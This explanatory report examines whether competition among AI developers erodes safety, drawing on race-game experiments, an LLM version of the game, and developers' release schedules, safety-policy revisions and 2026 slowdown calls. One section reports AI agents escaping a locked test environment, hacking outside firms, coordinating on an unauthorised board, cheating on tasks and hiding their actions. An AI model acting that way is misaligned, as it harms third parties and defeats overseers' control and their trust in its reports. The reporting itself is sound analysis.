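Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

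The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group played Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. People from South Africa made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk at all, which is surprising given how much they stood to lose.

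### Copying the rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had themselves just played Safe, the coefficient for this effect in the full regression is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of playing it divided by the chance of not playing it) by about 1.8. If such a player had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival played Unsafe.

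The evidence for this effect is not strong. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline, and with that type the odds ratio is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74, so players who were behind took more risk. But this result is barely statistically significant, and only when the regression includes the player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were taking risks anyway.

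Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.2 times the odds of playing Unsafe later, but the difference was again not statistically significant in the full regression.

To make sense of these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, a simulation in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random. It has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
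- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

Always Safe does badly because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. A player who opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent finishes half a step ahead of a player using Always Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that single Unsafe move carries a 6.7% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103.

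When simulated players strongly favour higher earnings, Always Unsafe dominates at 10% risk, the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies dominates at 60%, and Conditionally Safe dominates at 90%. The predicted rates of Unsafe play are 99%, 98% and 2%, far from the 64%, 56% and 56% in the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by making imitation less sensitive to earnings and adding more random choices. A simulated player then copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean that earnings had no influence. The model plausibly explains how copying could keep Unsafe play going, but with that much noise it doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way.

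Conditionally Safe does best at 90% because, against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind and so avoids the setback, which only race winners can suffer. In this experiment the risk was entirely private, but no frontier developer could protect itself from a catastrophe by coming second.

The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how often participants would have chosen Unsafe on their own, which is the comparison that defines a race. Some surely would have, since Unsafe paid more in every round. Even the effect of the rival's last move may not be solely a reaction to that move, because each move depended on everything both players had done before. Pairing participants with a computer that moved at random would settle that. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure on developers, which may be wise, but they never varied that pressure.

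### Contests that vary the competition

Economists have studied competition for a prize in simpler games. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 Norwegian students 100 tokens each at the start of every round, for 15 rounds. Students could bet any number of tokens on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying out. Whoever in the group then had the most tokens won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

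Students' best choice was always to bet nothing. Against three rivals who all bet, a student who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A student who bets has only a 20% chance of winning the lottery. Yet the average bet was 18 tokens with one rival and 37 with three. It rose to about 51 when students with three rivals also learned the winner's total after each round. Eriksen and Kvaløy adjusted the prize so that adding rivals didn't change expected earnings. Since betting nothing was still best, students had no sensible reason to bet more against more rivals. The result is the best evidence here that competition itself makes people take more risk.

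Students bet more after a round in which the winner had finished with a high total, which is relevant to whether developers should disclose their progress. This supports the warning by Armstrong and colleagues that information can make a race more dangerous, though here the danger came from misjudgement rather than calculation. Because the students saw something like a leaderboard, the result is stronger evidence against publishing detailed scores than against monitoring.

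Results from other contests are more mixed. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared two-player contests with eight-player ones, and varied how strongly small differences in performance affected who won. Players were especially likely to take risks when they had many rivals and small differences mattered a lot. Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, varied how competitive a task was while keeping the pay equivalent, then measured how much risk people took afterwards. Competition had no significant effect, and if anything made people more cautious. Competition may therefore encourage people to take risks to win a contest without making them more willing to take risks in general.

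Experiments on patent races, where players pay to advance towards a prize, also complicate the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a theory in which the leader invests more than the follower and pulls away. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the results gave the theory only limited support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, assigned players their starting positions, which avoids the problem of risk-takers putting themselves in front. Players who were level invested most and followers least, with leaders in between. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition led level firms to invest more and laggards to invest less.

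These results may be compatible with those of the race experiment. Investing costs money that a player who is far behind will probably lose, whereas an Unsafe move costs nothing at the time and may be the only way to catch up. A struggling AI developer could either give up on the frontier or cut its safety testing. The danger from speed seems greatest when the contest is close, as in the 2016 model of Armstrong and colleagues.

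Kassab and Xie summarise an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish line. If the same holds for AI, developers would find it easiest to agree on the pace of development while superintelligence seemed distant, and would have the most trouble keeping to that agreement once it seemed close.

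### The same game with language models

In August 2026 Han and Fernández Domingos joined a larger team that had AI language models play the race game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models play against copies of itself, under the same rules and risk levels as the human participants. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

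| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but averages hide most of the differences in how people and models played. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. It played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to what the evolutionary model predicts but quite unlike how people played. GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe whatever the risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it did little to predict the choices of either OpenAI model.

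A single line in the prompt could outweigh all of this. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Several game-theory models predict that crowded races are more dangerous, but these results are a poor test of that because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risk in last place than in the lead (33% against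 20%). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it took more risk in the lead, perhaps because companies that often chose Unsafe had become the leaders.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Retelling the game as a different story changed its rate of Unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence about how companies would behave, since rewording the prompt can change the results substantially.

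### From participants to boards

The human experiments are better evidence, but their conditions were very different from those in which a company's board makes decisions. A participant on Prolific spent about 20 minutes playing an anonymous opponent for a £2 prize, and the two could not talk, make a contract or call in a regulator. A board has advisers and months to think. Its members may know their rivals personally, and they answer to investors who may want speed.

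Copying the rival is the habit most likely to carry over to real AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people behave similarly in experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Executives also have better reasons to watch a competitor than strangers playing for small sums do. Players who copy Unsafe moves also copy Safe ones, so if a developer slowed down and its rivals could see that it had, they might slow down too.

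The students' overbetting is harder to extrapolate. Many students corrected the mistake with practice. When they had one rival, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last. Far fewer corrected it when they had three rivals and were told about the winner. Experienced executives might recognize the mistake sooner, but they would have no practice rounds in a race to superintelligence.

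None of these participants faced a disaster that would also harm their rival and everyone else. People might take more care if other lives were at stake, or less if they thought the rival would cause the disaster anyway. An experiment could test this by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, and having some participants face the same risk with no rival.

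## What the developers' releases, testing and safety policies show

The public record on frontier developers includes release dates, test reports, safety policies and occasional leaks. Proving from that record that competition makes their models less safe requires showing that a rival changed what a company did and that the change reduced safety. Most of the evidence supports only one of these claims, and some supports neither.

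### Release dates

These are some of the main models that the three best-known developers have released since 2023:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March 14) | Claude (March 14), Claude 2 (July 11) | Gemini 1.0 (December 6) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (September 12) | Claude 3 (March 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 15), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 11) |
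| 2025 | o3 (April 16), GPT-5 (August 7), GPT-5.2 (December 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24), Claude 4 (May 22), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 (July 9), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5), Claude Fable 5 (mid-year) | Gemini 4 Carbon (October 28), Gemini 4 Neon (November 18) |

OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, but GPT-5.2 only four months after GPT-5. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

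Some launches look timed around a rival's announcements. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. But moving a finished model's launch by a few days to draw attention away from a rival doesn't make the model less safe.

A clearer example of a rival changing what a developer did comes from December 2025. Just after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red", The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 within days. These events are not evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less.

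Releases would probably have sped up without a race too, so the faster pace fits other explanations as well as it fits the race argument. The companies have far more chips than in 2023 and better tools for writing code. They have also moved from one large update a year towards several smaller ones, which adds releases without necessarily adding progress. Smaller updates might even be safer, since each new model differs less from one that people already know.

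### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* connects these reports with the new safety policy OpenAI published days later, which relies on automated tests backed up by in-depth reviews.

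If the sources were right, OpenAI shortened its testing at least partly because of rivals, which would support most of the race argument. It would still be unclear whether the shorter tests were worse. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

That defence has some merit. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on October 6 with an automated system, which it compared with five months of outside searches. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, but it suggests that a few days of testing in 2026 can do what once took much longer.

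Other tests can't be hurried. To learn whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers may have to watch people work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Fast development can therefore reduce safety by making test results out of date, even if developers skip no tests and have no rivals.

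Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a *model card*, the document describing a model's tests and limitations, and published one about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental. Until the card came out, the public was using a leading model without knowing how Google had tested it. The delay doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests, and nobody has shown that a competitor's schedule caused it.

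By 2026 the developers were having trouble interpreting their own tests. In February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, which is its threshold for extra precautions. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had judged that the threshold was not met.

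Outsiders have gained some access, so testing has not simply got worse every year. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A change that looks like a relaxation may also be sensible. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

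### Clauses about rivals

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks state that the developer's response depends on what its competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the best-known example of a safety policy that may change in response to competitors. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

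The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants that help can already get it. Each developer could therefore relax its safeguards in turn and truthfully claim to have added almost no risk. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, since outsiders would at least know about it.

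Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Dropping the tests reduced safety work more immediately than the clause, which might never apply, but OpenAI did not make that decision conditional on what anyone else did.

OpenAI later added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws including the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI commits to keep using and revising the earlier framework as well.

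### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the version in force from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security wasn't ready. This promise did not depend on what rivals were doing.

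A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still disagree about whether the original plan ever called for Anthropic to pause even if other developers did not.

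The rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The policy now requires delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

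| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training until the required security is ready | Delay as needed, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe | Pause training until the required security is ready | Delay until Anthropic matches their safety |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic formally lowers its requirements | No commitment to delay |

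The last row shows the situation the race argument is about. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark.

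The new rules closely resemble models of AI races. Anthropic now promises full caution only when it is well ahead, which is also when the leader is fully cautious in Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model. Its promise to match careful rivals resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for changing its promise. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the precautions planned for later models also looked impossible for a company to achieve alone. RAND says the highest security level in its study, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards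 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but chose to change the promise instead.

The revision also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must then both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to relax its safety standards in secret, but they don't require it to stop.

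Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* soften the change slightly. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In the July version, which was still the latest on December 2, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't cover.

This revision is the strongest public evidence that competition weakens safety policy, because Anthropic itself cited rivals as a reason for withdrawing a promise. It is weaker evidence about safety in practice, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and might have broken the old promise under pressure anyway. But outsiders lost a commitment that they could have held the company to.

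### Money

Frontier models are enormously expensive to build, and investors expect a return. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and would end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. Some of the construction depends on borrowing. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025.

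A developer that has issued bonds must pay interest on them whether or not its next model is ready. Shareholders can wait for a model that needs more work, at least for a while. Debt therefore puts pressure on a developer to release something soon, even if it has no rivals. Competition adds to this pressure when investors move their money to whichever developer is ahead.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Investors did not appear to punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

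One morning's trading is weak evidence. The announcement came with proposals for regulation, and rumours of a major breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend, so investors may have been buying for other reasons. A six-week delay also matters little to a company whose value depends on profits many years away. Still, the shares didn't fall, which counts against the claim that the stock market makes delay impossible.

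### Models held back

Developers have sometimes held back finished models. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly for fear of setting off a race, TIME reported in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. A company can choose to wait, as Anthropic did, but it might fall behind if its competitors don't wait too.

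In 2026 some of the restraint came from the US government, which asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 and directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their abilities in cyberattack. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the directive a "White House shutdown". These cases suggest that a government can slow a release, though they don't show that companies hold back voluntarily. If the government treats all developers alike, none has to fear falling behind by complying.

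That November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources said the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it was growing dangerously fast. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

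A company competing only for customers would have little reason to withhold its best product, so the report counts against the simplest story of a rush to market. It is much weaker evidence against a race to superintelligence, because a developer can use a model it refuses to sell to build the next one, giving up revenue without falling behind. The public and rival companies would also know less about its progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

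The six-week delay is better counter-evidence because it affects *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not far enough along by January.

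So a developer can slow down alone, at least a little and at least when it is near the front. It is unclear whether it can do so for long. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable ones, but Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference may roughly show how much more Anthropic would slow down if its rivals had to do the same. It could also reflect ordinary caution about an untested rule.

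Public criticism may have contributed to the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before the company's stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports these events but doesn't claim that they caused the delay.

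### Safety practices that spread

Companies copy each other's precautions as well as their products. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Eleven companies besides Anthropic now have such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic says that some competitors also adopted filters like its own for blocking help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks in writing their AI rules.

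Amodei attributes much of this to competition for staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. It is plausible that rivalry improves safety in this way, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else.

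The developers that copied the first pause commitment could also copy a decision to drop it. If the company that wrote it no longer thinks it can keep such a commitment alone, the others have less reason to keep theirs.

The most recent independent grades are poor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic came first in five of the areas, yet received only a C+ overall. TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026) gives some of the other grades:

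| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports a think tank's warning that the industry as a whole was failing to address "existential" threats. The low grades show that safety falls short of the graders' standards, but they don't show that competition is the cause, because a developer with no rivals might also have earned a C.

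The ranking fits poorly with a simple version of the race argument. The three companies best known for pushing the frontier got the best grades, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which are further back, failed. Followers may be neglecting safety to catch up, as the weaker teams do in some versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. An equally plausible explanation is that large companies can afford more safety staff and longer policies.

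Changes at each company over time are more informative than the ranking, and most of the changes in the July reports are for the worse. The leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Meta, however, improved its grade despite facing the same competition.

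## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 five days later. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence.

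OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement did not commit it to anything in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic had gone further on June 4, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

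### The Hugging Face incident

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the agents had broken out to cheat on their assigned tasks and had hidden what they were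 doing.

The economic damage was minimal, but people who worried about losing control of AI could now point to an example. It is less clear whether competition contributed to the incident. In late September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If they did so to keep up with rivals, the incident would be strong evidence for the race argument, but executives can also ignore warnings because they are busy or overconfident.

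OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The company still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

### Warnings from staff

Three days after that release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Mowshowitz (2026), in a post with the same title, summarises Pachocki as promising that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself where necessary, but saying that it couldn't solve the problem alone.

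On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The two announcements are consistent, because Pachocki was worried partly about how useful AI was becoming for building more AI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, accusing both of racing to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

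### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the recent acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he urged all frontier developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

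1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them on a continuing basis. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

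Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second contains the actual slowing down, and no company can carry it out alone.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

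The other leaders replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct, adding that "the details need working through".

Nobody had said how much slower development should go, how to measure its speed or when to start, so the agreement lacked nearly everything that would make it a slowdown. Still, four fierce competitors were willing to say publicly that they were going too fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's expectations about its rival can determine whether the firm races, so even a vague announcement might help if rivals believed it.

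There were reasons to doubt that the companies would slow down. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but the company was soon seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

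### How far to believe the insiders

Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) that frontier labs are lousy messengers on AI safety but that it would be foolish to ignore them.

Leaders of these companies see things that outsiders mostly don't, including unreleased models, failed tests and the arguments over whether to ship. But they also gain from being believed, because a warning that a product may overpower humanity also advertises the product. Berkowitz suggests they had another motive, since putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

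Self-interest explains some of the statements better than others. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic two months before its stock-market listing, and he accused both companies. Hubinger kept his job but said publicly that his employer had no plan for its hardest problem. Neither had an obvious commercial motive. By contrast, the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, and companies therefore tend to list every risk they can.

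Inside knowledge is also limited. Amodei knows how fast research is moving at Anthropic but not at Google, and nobody has inside knowledge of what a swarm of agents will be able to do next year. The number of people giving warnings may also be misleading, since many of them read one another's posts and were reacting to the same incident.

The most important claim for the race argument is that a company would slow down if its rivals did. It is also the hardest to test, because a company would say this whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or had no intention of doing so and wanted someone else to blame. Companies' behaviour is better evidence, particularly when they give something up by showing restraint.

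### Regulatory capture and the question of who decides

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, proposed a test of this kind on the night of Amodei's essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Large AI companies might, for example, support expensive testing requirements because a start-up couldn't afford to meet them. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) took up the argument that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

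Some people outside the right shared the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, made the fullest version of this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, which favours Anthropic. He also objects that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, which lends some weight to the second point.

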